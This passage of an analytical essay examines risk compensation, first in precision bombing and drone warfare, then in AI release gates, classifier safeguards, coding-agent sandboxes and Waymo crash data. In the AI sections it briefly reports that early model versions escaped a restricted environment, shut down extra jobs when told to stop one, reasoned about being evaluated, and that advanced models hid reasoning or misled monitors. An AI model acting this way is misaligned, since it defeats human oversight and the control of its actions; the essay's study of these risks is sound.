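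Air attacks probably killed fewer civilians in Kosovo than in the Gulf War, but about twice as many in Afghanistan as in Kosovo, by Conetta's count. The rise is consistent with backfire, but nobody has shown that more accurate bombs caused it. One would also expect a higher toll from a war to overthrow a government, with few fixed targets and no disagreements among allies to slow it down. Kaplan's remark about emboldened commanders is the most direct support for risk compensation here, but it rests on one comparison of two very different wars.

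The counts are not firm evidence of whether more or fewer civilians died than would have without an air campaign, because they leave out any deaths the bombing prevented. Serbian forces were killing civilians in Kosovo before NATO attacked, and Islamic State was killing them in Mosul. A ground war instead of the bombing might have killed more people or fewer. The counts also don't establish whether governments would have fought the same wars with only unguided bombs.

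## Whether precise weapons make governments readier to use force

Commanders already at war can use accurate bombs to attack targets they would otherwise have spared. The same accuracy can also lead governments to start a campaign they would have avoided or stay in one they would have ended. The records of a single war would not show this, because deaths in each campaign could fall while the number of campaigns grew.

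Conetta thinks better targeting has lowered the threshold for going to war. His evidence is that since the end of the Cold War the United States has run air campaigns in a dozen countries, none of which threatened its survival. Precise weapons caused this only if governments expected fewer deaths, that expectation lowered the political risk of fighting, and the lower risk led them into campaigns they would otherwise have avoided.

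In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) use a model of two states bargaining under the threat of war to explain why lower losses from fighting might matter. Suppose the states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting. Each expects a net 30 from war, so both prefer any settlement that gives the first state between 30 and 70. If a new weapon cuts the first state's losses to 5, it will hold out for at least 45. A peaceful settlement is still possible, but the range both states would accept shrinks from 40 points to 25.

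Precise weapons can make governments readier to use force by sparing civilians or by sparing the attacker's own forces. A drone does both, because it can watch a target for hours while its pilot sits thousands of miles away. The two effects need separate evidence, since a government that fights more because its own soldiers are safe is not responding to greater safety for civilians.

### American wars before and after 1990

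According to Conetta, overt US military operations killed about 2,000 people from 1976 to 1989, and about 50,000 between the first Gulf War and early 2004. Both figures include combatants. Deaths rose from roughly 140 a year to 3,800 a year as guided weapons became common.

The Cold War also ended between the two periods. Conetta writes that fear of nuclear escalation and of another Vietnam had held the United States back. The Soviet collapse eased both fears, victory in the Gulf added confidence, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 made distant wars much easier to justify at home. He argues that a country's war aims and its readiness to fight determine the death toll more than its weapons do, and he doesn't offer the comparison as proof that accuracy caused the deaths.

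The choice of years also affects the comparison. The first period begins just after the Vietnam War, so an earlier start would make the age of unguided bombs look far bloodier. The word "overt" also leaves out the covert wars of the 1980s. In the second period, Conetta's estimates for the 2001 Afghan campaign and the 2003 invasion of Iraq come to between 12,000 and 16,000 deaths, excluding Iraqi civilians. Much of the rest of that period's total must come from the 1991 Gulf War. Precision can hardly explain that war, since it began with Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and more than nine in ten of the weapons used were unguided.

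### Sparing one's own soldiers

In 1995, Bosnian Serb forces shot down the American pilot Scott O'Grady, whose six days in hiding became a major news story. A Predator drone went down over Bosnia that August, and few people noticed. Such episodes suggest that losing a machine does a government less political harm than losing a pilot, but researchers disagree about how much military deaths affect support for war. The political scientist John Mueller found that support fell as casualties rose in Korea and Vietnam. Others have found that the public cares more about whether a war will succeed.

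*The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (Walsh and Schulzke 2015) tested how the means and goal of an attack affect public support for it. Each of 3,784 Americans recruited online read one of 12 versions of a news story about a planned US attack in Yemen. The versions differed in the means (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) and the goal, such as fighting terrorists or stopping mass killings. Participants supported drone attacks more than ground attacks for every goal, but the difference was modest, about as large as the usual gap in support between men and women. Average support stayed between "somewhat approve" and "somewhat disapprove" throughout.

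For their book, Walsh and Schulzke ran a similar experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and another 1,202 recruited online. This time the target was always Al Qaeda. Support for drones and piloted aircraft did not differ significantly. In the representative sample, the odds of strongly supporting an attack were 28 percent lower for ground troops than for drones, after adjusting for traits such as age and party. For example, if 40 percent strongly supported a drone attack, about 32 percent would strongly support a ground attack. Participants expected fewer American casualties from drones but did not expect fewer civilian deaths or a better chance of success, so the safety of American troops probably explains the difference.

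Even this may be too high, because people who read that the government has chosen drones may infer something else about the conflict, for instance that it is especially dangerous for ground troops. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, removed that clue by telling participants that the weather had determined the choice. In three experiments, they found no difference between support for using drones and for using ground troops.

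These experiments concern attacks that have not yet begun. If voters turn against a war mainly because soldiers die, a drone campaign could last for years without those deaths to erode support. Drones might therefore do more to prolong wars than to start them, but none of these experiments followed public opinion through a long campaign.

### Sparing civilians

In 2013, Walsh and Schulzke described four versions of an attack on insurgent hideouts in Pakistan. They varied the weapon and told participants what share of the people killed in similar attacks had been civilians. After asking participants what they thought of the plan, they told them that the attack had killed the insurgents and some civilians.

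| Planned attack | Civilian share of deaths in similar attacks | Average rating of the plan (1 = strongly approve, 4 = strongly disapprove) | Change in satisfaction after civilians died (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise, by drone | 3% | 2.36 | fell 0.63 |
| Precise, by piloted aircraft | 3% | 2.32 | fell 0.59 |
| Less precise, by piloted aircraft | 35% | 3.01 | rose 0.09 |
| Least precise, by piloted aircraft | 50% | 3.14 | rose 0.09 |

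Precision raised approval substantially, but removing the pilot barely changed it. The comparison may understate the effect of removing the pilot, because the insurgents in the stories had no weapons that could reach the piloted aircraft. Still, it shows that people are much more willing to approve an attack when they expect few civilian deaths. Risk compensation depends on this effect, though the scenario involved a strike on insurgents already fighting American troops, not the start of a new war.

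The last column shows an effect in the opposite direction. People who had expected a clean strike were more disappointed when civilians died. They also wanted to pay victims' families more when the weapon was a drone, about $30,000 compared with $27,000 for the less precise bombs. Walsh (2013), in *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force*, argues that accurate weapons raise expectations and so lower tolerance for attacks that kill civilians. A government may find a precise campaign easier to begin but then face more criticism for each mistake.

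Other experiments find that Americans care about foreign civilians. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use* describes one in which participants preferred strikes with fewer civilian deaths even when those strikes were less likely to succeed. The foreign policy outlet Inkstick reports on six experiments by Roblin, in which support fell as civilian deaths went from accidental to foreseeable to intentional. Yet Mueller reviewed polls from the Second World War through the 1990s and concluded that civilian deaths had little influence on American opinion. People in an experiment see the expected number of deaths, whereas many voters in a real war never see a figure.

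### From public approval to the use of force

A change in public opinion leads to more wars only if it changes what leaders do. Leaders sometimes fight without majority support, and sometimes they have so much support that the choice of weapon makes no difference. Walsh and Schulzke write that more than 70 percent of Americans favored invading Iraq in 2003, although the plan involved a large ground army. They think drones could change a decision only when opinion is closely divided.

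There is less evidence about leaders themselves. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) cites research by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider that found US presidents are more likely to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. That preference could lead to more operations, or to the same operations with fewer pilots at risk.

The early history of the Predator drone is a more direct example. In 2000, an unarmed Predator over Afghanistan filmed a man who looked like Osama bin Laden. Officials did not order an attack, and one difficulty was that he might move while a cruise missile flew hundreds of miles. The CIA then asked for permission to put missiles on the drone. The armed drone was supposed to be more accurate against a moving person and to make possible an attack that officials had not ordered before, in a country where the United States was not yet at war.

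Pakistan later became the main test case. Walsh and Schulzke report 4 American drone strikes there in 2007, 34 in 2008, 53 in 2009 and 119 in 2010, followed by 73 in 2011 and 48 in 2012. Accuracy did not change fast enough to explain these swings. In early 2008, American officials stopped requiring that the target be a named militant leader and began to allow strikes on armed groups that merely behaved like militants. They tightened the rules in 2012, but the number of strikes was already falling by then.

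Rules can explain the pace of the strikes without explaining why there was a campaign. The United States was not officially at war in Pakistan, and President Obama, who greatly expanded the strikes, had promised to bring troops home from other wars, so an invasion was an unlikely alternative. More plausible alternatives were occasional raids, operations by Pakistan's army, which had already failed to take the region, or leaving the militants alone. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimates that about 421 drone strikes in Pakistan killed between 2,476 and 3,989 people, and that 11 to 39 percent of the dead were civilians. The Pakistan campaign is probably the best case for the view that a weapon made a campaign possible, but the drones' range and the safety of their pilots may have mattered as much as the drones' accuracy.

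### Easier to start, less likely to spread

Even if drones lead states to use force more often, they may make each confrontation less dangerous. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed rebels Turkey supported.

Lin-Greenberg tested this difference with 28 participants who had military experience, divided into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. All three teams that lost a crewed plane and its four crew members recommended military strikes, and none of the four teams that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were the same three that lost a crewed plane.

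The discussions suggest why. Members of one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Teams that had lost a crew talked about recovering the bodies and preventing further attacks on Americans. In a separate survey, 158 US military officers also preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot had been rescued.

Seven short games played by officers can't predict what a president would do. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that rivals may be more willing to shoot at drones because they expect little retaliation. Lin-Greenberg (2025) concludes in *The Remote Revolution* that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. Together, these effects could raise or lower the number of wars. If drones turned 10 confrontations with a 10 percent chance of war into 30 with a 2 percent chance, the expected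 number of wars would fall from 1 to 0.6. If the chance were 5 percent instead, it would rise to 1.5. Nobody has measured the real rates. The lower risk of escalation also applies mainly between states that can threaten each other, and it does little for villagers living under repeated strikes.

### The argument against humane war

The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps think drones weaken democracy's control over war. Walsh and Schulzke quote them calling drones "a win–win proposition for the president," who can look strong on defense without losing soldiers. Voters who face no danger have less reason to ask whether a war is necessary, and leaders have less need to persuade them. Kaag and Kreps also worry that if a war appears to spare civilians, people may stop asking whether it should be fought.

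The historian Samuel Moyn develops this second worry in *Humane* (2021). He argues that after September 11, many American lawyers and activists worked to make war less brutal, for example by opposing torture, and put much less effort into ending it. In his view, they helped produce a cleaner kind of war that the public could tolerate indefinitely. He objects that concern about how the United States fights has displaced opposition to its fighting at all, though he doesn't want wars to be crueler.

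The survey evidence only modestly supports Kaag and Kreps's argument about the safety of soldiers. It supports the argument about civilians more strongly, because expected civilian deaths changed approval so much in the 2013 experiment. But Moyn's argument also requires that the brutality of war once restrained governments, and Vietnam is a poor example of that. The United States fought there for years while killing far more civilians than in its later air wars. If Mueller is right that voters hardly reacted to those deaths, then reducing civilian deaths removed little restraint on the government.

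The journalist Zack Beauchamp and the philosopher Julian Savulescu accept that safer weapons make war easier, but argue that this is sometimes good. They say governments rarely risk their soldiers' lives to save foreigners, so drones could make them more willing to stop mass killings. Drone operators can also hold their fire, because waiting doesn't endanger them. But in Walsh and Schulzke's 2015 experiment, participants supported humanitarian attacks by piloted aircraft slightly more than attacks by drones. For Americans at least, piloted aircraft seem to be enough to make such interventions acceptable.

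NATO's bombing of Bosnian Serb forces in 1995 is the strongest example. It killed few civilians and, together with ground offensives by Croatian and Bosnian forces, pushed the Serbs to negotiate the peace agreement that ended a war in which about 100,000 people had died. Even Conetta, who argues that America's recent wars have left instability behind, treats Bosnia as a partial exception. NATO also intervened in Libya in 2011 to protect civilians, and the United States carried out 145 drone strikes there in six months, but Conetta blames that operation for feeding conflict across the Sahel.

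## How safety evidence opens AI systems to wider use

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, each publish a release gate, a rule that lets the company deploy a system or give it more freedom once it meets stated safety conditions. A safeguard is anything that lowers the chance or size of harm from an AI system, such as a filter on dangerous requests. A better safeguard can help a system meet the conditions of a release gate, much as a more accurate bomb can help a strike meet a casualty cut-off.

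### From dangerous capability to release

Some AI companies test whether a new model can do certain dangerous things before they sell access to it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds. A model crosses one of them if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The other three cover help with new weapons of this kind, sabotage by AI systems that an organization relies on heavily, and AI that can automate the work of a top research team. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. A model with High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one with Critical capability could create new ones.

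If the model crosses a threshold, the company adds safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers to guard against misuse involving weapons. These are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from them, and it pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards.

The company then judges the remaining risk. At OpenAI, a model rated High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment, and one rated Critical needs them during development too. An internal safety group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain whether it believes the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks.

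OpenAI applied its gate to a model called Astra in 2026. In August it slowed the release because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), it also introduced monitoring that added about 20 percent in computing overhead, and began revising the framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

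OpenAI still planned to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The highest danger rating therefore delayed the release and changed its terms, but did not keep the model from the public.

### Release gates and casualty cut-offs

| | US air strike | Anthropic | OpenAI |
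|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | Civilians inside the danger area | Model crosses a capability threshold | Model reaches High or Critical capability |
| Adjustment | Smaller bomb, different fuze or angle | Classifiers, access controls, monitoring | Safeguards before release, and during development if Critical |
| Final judgment | Expected deaths against a cut-off, and harm against military advantage | Risks against benefits to the world | Whether safeguards reduce severe risk enough |
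| Fixed limit on total harm | None | None | None |

A commander can order any number of strikes that each fall under the cut-off. A release gate is looser in this respect, because the company approves a model once and customers then use it as often as they like. Suppose reviewers accept a model that gives one dangerous answer in every 10 million requests. At 100 million requests a day, it gives 10 such answers daily. If use grows to a billion requests a day, it gives 100 without anyone having to approve the increase.

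Anthropic's risk reports come closer to measuring total harm because they cover all the company's deployed models together. But Anthropic weighs the risk against the models' benefits, which also grow with use, so it could accept more total risk as its models become more popular.

Companies can also loosen their requirements for deployment, as the military did when it let lower-ranking commanders approve riskier strikes. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and stopped promising to meet its strictest standards regardless of what competitors do. It argues that if careful developers pause alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The argument may be right, but because of the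 change, wider deployment after February 2026 doesn't necessarily reflect safer models.

AI use differs from air strikes in other ways. A bomb is meant to destroy, while most uses of an AI model help the user, so growth in AI use is much more often worth some added risk. The military also forecasts a number of casualties, however roughly, whereas Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It therefore relies on written arguments, which experts may judge differently.

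AI failures are also less independent than those of guided bombs. When one bomb misses, the guidance on the next still works. Copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so a jailbreak that works on one may work on millions until the company fixes it. The fix can then protect all of them at once.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reports that the company limited access to selected defenders because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws to release widely.

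The limit applied only to outsiders. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the danger that the model will act against its developers' wishes, reports that Anthropic's staff used the model heavily for coding, generating data and other tasks, sometimes with little human involvement. Anthropic rated the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models.

About two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public under the name Claude Fable 5. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the company's 319-page safety documentation in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. When classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or the development of advanced AI, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Mowshowitz, this happens with roughly 5 percent of ordinary queries. Users must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days,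 which makes misuse easier to trace.

The underlying model was no less dangerous than before. Mythos 5, the version without Fable's added restrictions, was slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. In one biology exercise, two-person teams using Mythos 5 took 16 hours to produce plans that experts estimated would have taken 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic released Fable 5 because it trusted the classifiers, which it considered extremely difficult but not impossible to break.

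This is the clearest case of a safeguard making a wider release possible. Mowshowitz argues that without the classifiers, Opus would have handled all of the public's queries instead of 5 percent of them. The effect on misuse depends on how many more people tried to misuse the model. If a classifier stopped 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, the number getting through would return to its old level once dangerous requests grew a hundredfold. Moving from a few selected customers to the general public could plausibly cause growth that large. But the selected customers could also use abilities that Fable's users cannot, so the two groups' requests are hard to compare.

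Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell narrowly short of its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) had revised that threshold on May 26, shortly before the release, to more closely match the threat it worried about. That description doesn't make clear whether the new threshold was easier or harder to cross. Mowshowitz thinks the model had probably reached the danger the threshold is meant to identify, even if it had not met the technical definition.

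Customers then pushed for fewer restrictions. At launch, Anthropic planned to weaken Fable's help with developing advanced AI without telling the affected users, which it expected to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. After an angry reaction, it reversed the decision within 48 hours and made the safeguard visible, with the older model answering flagged requests. A visible safeguard is easier to probe for weaknesses, so the company warned that it would have to block more harmless requests for a while. Axios reported that by September it had released updated models meant to address complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals. A company can reduce refusals with better classifiers, without letting more dangerous requests through, or by lowering its standard for what to block, and customers may not notice the difference.

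Governments can have an AI system withdrawn after a company releases it. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) mentions in passing that the US government had Fable 5 pulled in June. By September, Vonk was using its successor, Fable 5.1.

Safety evidence probably determined when and how Anthropic released the model, while competition and capability gave it the reason to release one. Around that time, Anthropic and OpenAI both released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. A company in that position has strong reasons to sell its best product. If the classifiers had failed, Anthropic might have waited longer, or might have accepted weaker safeguards once a rival offered a similar model.

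### ChatGPT's looser limits

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT fairly restrictive out of concern for users' mental health. He said it had since reduced the serious risks and could now safely relax the limits in most cases. He promised a ChatGPT with more personality within weeks, and erotica for verified adults in December.

Few executives have said so plainly that a safety improvement would lead to looser limits. Altman's post gave no figures for the improvement, but later that month OpenAI reported that its updated model gave undesirable answers 65 to 80 percent less often in difficult mental-health conversations. It also estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. With a 65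 percent reduction, the number of undesirable answers would return to its old level if the number of difficult mental-health conversations nearly tripled.

Those figures don't show whether a warmer, less restricted ChatGPT made such conversations more common or led some users to depend on it in harmful ways. OpenAI also kept or added some limits while relaxing others for adults. It postponed the erotica into 2026, and its *Safety* page lists new protections for teenagers in October 2026.

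Altman's post also suggests a commercial motive. He acknowledged that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental-health problems. A company competing for users would want to remove such restrictions whether or not the risk had fallen. The safety work may have led OpenAI to relax them, or it may only have made that decision easier to defend.

### Agents that ask less often

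Early coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on a user's computer, usually asked for approval before changing a file or running a command. This gave users a chance to catch mistakes, but people who approve dozens of requests an hour tend to stop reading them.

In October 2025, Anthropic introduced a sandbox for its agent, Claude Code. The sandbox restricts which files and network connections the agent can reach, so it can work freely inside those limits. In Anthropic's internal use, approval requests fell by 84 percent, which means a safeguard directly replaced human checks. If the sandbox works, the user loses almost nothing, because approval requests that go unread offered little protection anyway, but if the agent finds a way out, nobody is watching each step.

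In usage data Anthropic published in February 2026, new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent for new users. Many had apparently moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong.

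The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew, with the longest 0.1 percent of turns going from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was fairly smooth across new model releases, which suggests that growing trust and harder assignments mattered along with capability. Trust built on months without an accident is a response to perceived safety, so it can grow even if the agent has not become safer. Drivers who have never crashed may likewise think they are safer than they are.

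Capability probably explains more of the overall shift than safety evidence does. Anthropic says Mythos Preview is much more capable than any earlier model and is used more autonomously. People have little reason to leave an agent alone for an hour if it usually gets stuck after five minutes, however safe it is. Anthropic still withheld some permissions from the model, including permission to manage who can access the company's systems.

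The company also introduced a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use the model widely as an agent. Verma and Tkeshelashvili point out that the most worrying behavior appeared only later, during monitored use. Earlier versions of the model escaped a restricted environment and, when asked to stop one job, shut down others too. In tests, the final model privately considered whether it was being evaluated in about 29 percent of transcripts, which gives some support to Carlsmith's worry that models may behave well only because they are being tested.

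### Visible and hidden problems

The worry that safety work speeds up deployment is older than these releases. Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, OpenAI had trained language models on human feedback. People compared a model's answers, and further training made the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. This reduced some harmful answers, but it also made the models much better at following instructions. Because the same training made ChatGPT more useful, its success can't show how much improving safety alone would have increased use.

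In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), the computer engineer Wei Dai makes the general argument that solving legible safety problems removes a reason to delay deployment, and so leaves less time to work on illegible ones. Legible problems, such as a model helping terrorists build biological weapons, are those that company leaders and policymakers understand, so they are unlikely to allow deployment until the problems look solved. Illegible problems are hard to understand or easy to overlook, so leaders may deploy a system without solving them.

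Suppose researchers will solve a visible problem in three years and a hidden one in five, and that leaders deploy the system as soon as the visible one is solved. The system is then widely used for two years while it still has the hidden problem. If extra work solves the visible problem in one year instead, that period grows to four years.

Dai concludes that people worried about human extinction should work on hidden problems, above all by making them visible. Persuading leaders that such a problem is serious would be almost as good as solving it, since they would then hold back deployment. But solving a visible problem can do harm if others remain hidden.

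Release gates fit this argument well. Anthropic's four thresholds cover dangers that its leaders already recognize, and each comes with a description of adequate protection. Researchers who supply that protection help clear a model for release, and dangers outside the thresholds don't block it.

Many of the replies to Dai dispute that leaders would wait. One commenter noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler." Another expected competitive pressure to make leaders deploy even if they saw a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Dai answered that his argument could then apply only to the problems that do delay deployment. His reasoning still holds with that limit, but if there are very few such problems, it applies to very little safety work.

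Another commenter distrusted any argument that a plainly good improvement is bad because people will respond badly to it, and thought it better to fix the bad response. Dai replied that people who make AI more capable can use the same defense, by saying that their work becomes dangerous only if someone deploys a system too early or fails to secure it. The commenter thought capability research was different because it builds the dangerous thing directly.

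The AI researcher Paul Christiano's defense of human-feedback training suggests a more practical reply. In Dai's summary, researchers may have to solve visible problems in current models before they can solve harder, less visible ones in future models. If so, work on the visible problems speeds up both deployment and the later solutions, and the net effect depends on which it speeds up more. Dai questions whether the resulting methods are promising and asks whether it would be safer to work on problems that are even less visible.

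Deployment can also reveal hidden problems, as happened when Mythos Preview misbehaved during internal use. That weakens the case for waiting to deploy a system until researchers have found every flaw. But deployment helps only with failures that people notice and survive, and Dai is mainly concerned with failures that people might not notice or might not survive.

His argument is strongest when leaders are holding back because of a few known dangers, and the remaining dangers would appear too late to correct. It gives little reason to avoid work on reducing a chatbot's bad advice, for example, because users can see many of the failures and the company can fix them after release.

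### Models the companies hold back

In 2024, Trammell and his critic agreed that AI developers were showing little restraint. It is now easier to check whether leaders ever wait. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), for the November Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

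Some of the employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also debated whether to keep future models for internal use. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Anonymous sources may not represent the whole staff, and employees don't make the final decisions. Several told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Some evidence supports that fear. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours of the Defense Department cutting its use of Claude in a dispute with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Safety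 guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

Six days after Mills's report, however, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This is evidence against the idea that investors always punish restraint, though a single rise in the share price doesn't prove that restraint is profitable.

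Some withheld models are weaker evidence because they might have stayed inside the company however safe they were. In August, Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily and that it had no plans to release. The company told Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell.

Even excluding those models, the November accounts suggest that companies are now holding models back because of safety concerns. Their caution is good news, but it also creates the main condition for risk compensation. An AI company with a finished model can respond to safety improvements much faster than drivers, who may need years to notice that cars have become safer, or an air force, which has to build new bombs before it can use them. If a new monitoring method convinced the company's leaders that the model was safe enough, they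 could release the model to millions of people within weeks.

The effect of such a release depends on how much of the danger the method removes. The public could gain a great deal at little added risk if the method makes a powerful model far safer, but if it mainly makes the model look safer, the company will have given up its restraint for little gain in safety. Mills's sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write misleading explanations for human monitors, which makes it harder to rule out that the model mainly looks safer.

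In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and argues for going slowly enough to build it safely. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), Anthropic has also delayed the first main stage of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen security first. Training can begin if the security work succeeds.

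## AI on the road, in medicine and in war

A chatbot mostly causes harm when a person acts on its answer. Driverless cars, prescribing systems and targeting systems can contribute to an injury more directly, so laws, licensing boards and armies have usually required a person to make the decisions. AI's role has grown in all three fields in recent years, and safety evidence played a different part in each.

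### Driverless cars on city streets

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026).

Nobody can measure a driverless car's crash rate until the car has driven without a driver. Waymo therefore writes a safety case before releasing new software. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the remaining risk is reasonable. The crash record comes later, and the company now uses it to argue that its cars make streets safer.

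By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
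| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo publishes the reductions, and the crash counts are calculated from them by division. The intervals show how much each result could have varied by chance alone. They come from applying a standard formula for rare events to Waymo's counts and treating the human figures as exact.

The human figures come from police reports in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways and weighted toward the areas where its cars drive most. About 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74 percent below that instead of 82 percent. Waymo makes no such adjustment for the other two results.

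Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. A few more bad crashes would also change the result for serious injuries. If there had been 9 serious-injury crashes instead of 3, the reduction would be about 84 percent.

IIHS, which insurers fund, found a smaller advantage for crashes overall. Its researchers cleaned up the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles. That was 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers had, with a confidence interval of roughly 59 to 75 percent by the same formula. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers. For crashes with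 injuries, IIHS found a reduction of 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

Average human drivers are a fairly low standard, since some are drunk or half asleep and many drive old cars. Insurance claims allow a tougher comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo that covered 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars explain very little of the gap.

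If Waymo were using its safety advantage to take on riskier driving, its crash rate should have worsened as it expanded. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes an early comparison, at 7.1 million miles, that found 80 percent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. After 38 times as many miles, in more places, the reduction is 82 percent. The methods have changed a little, and a pooled figure can partly hide a recent decline in safety. But Waymo drove about 92 million miles in its four largest markets in the first half of 2026, more than a third of its total there, so a sharp decline would probably be visible.

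### Crashes avoided and crashes added

In September 2026, Waymo announced that its cars had prevented injuries to at least 841 people. The number is the difference between 1,024 expected injury crashes and 183 actual ones, counting one person per crash. It is correct only if every mile Waymo drove replaced a mile that an average human would have driven.

A robotaxi ride replaces human driving if the passenger would otherwise have taken a human-driven taxi, but it adds a car trip if they would have taken the subway or stayed home. The net effect on injuries depends on the proportion of each kind of ride.

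| Share of Waymo's miles that replaced human driving | Change in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 841 fewer |
| 75% | 585 fewer |
| 54% | 370 fewer |
| 18% | About none |
| 0% | 183 more |

At Waymo's present injury rate, its service reduces injury crashes if more than about 18 percent of its miles replace human driving. Waymo says on its website that the service could cause a net increase in crashes only by raising overall driving by more than 80 percent, but the arithmetic doesn't support that number. If the cars replaced no human driving, they would add crashes from the first mile. If driverless cars took over all driving at Waymo's present injury rate, mileage would have to grow more than fivefold before injury crashes returned to their old level.

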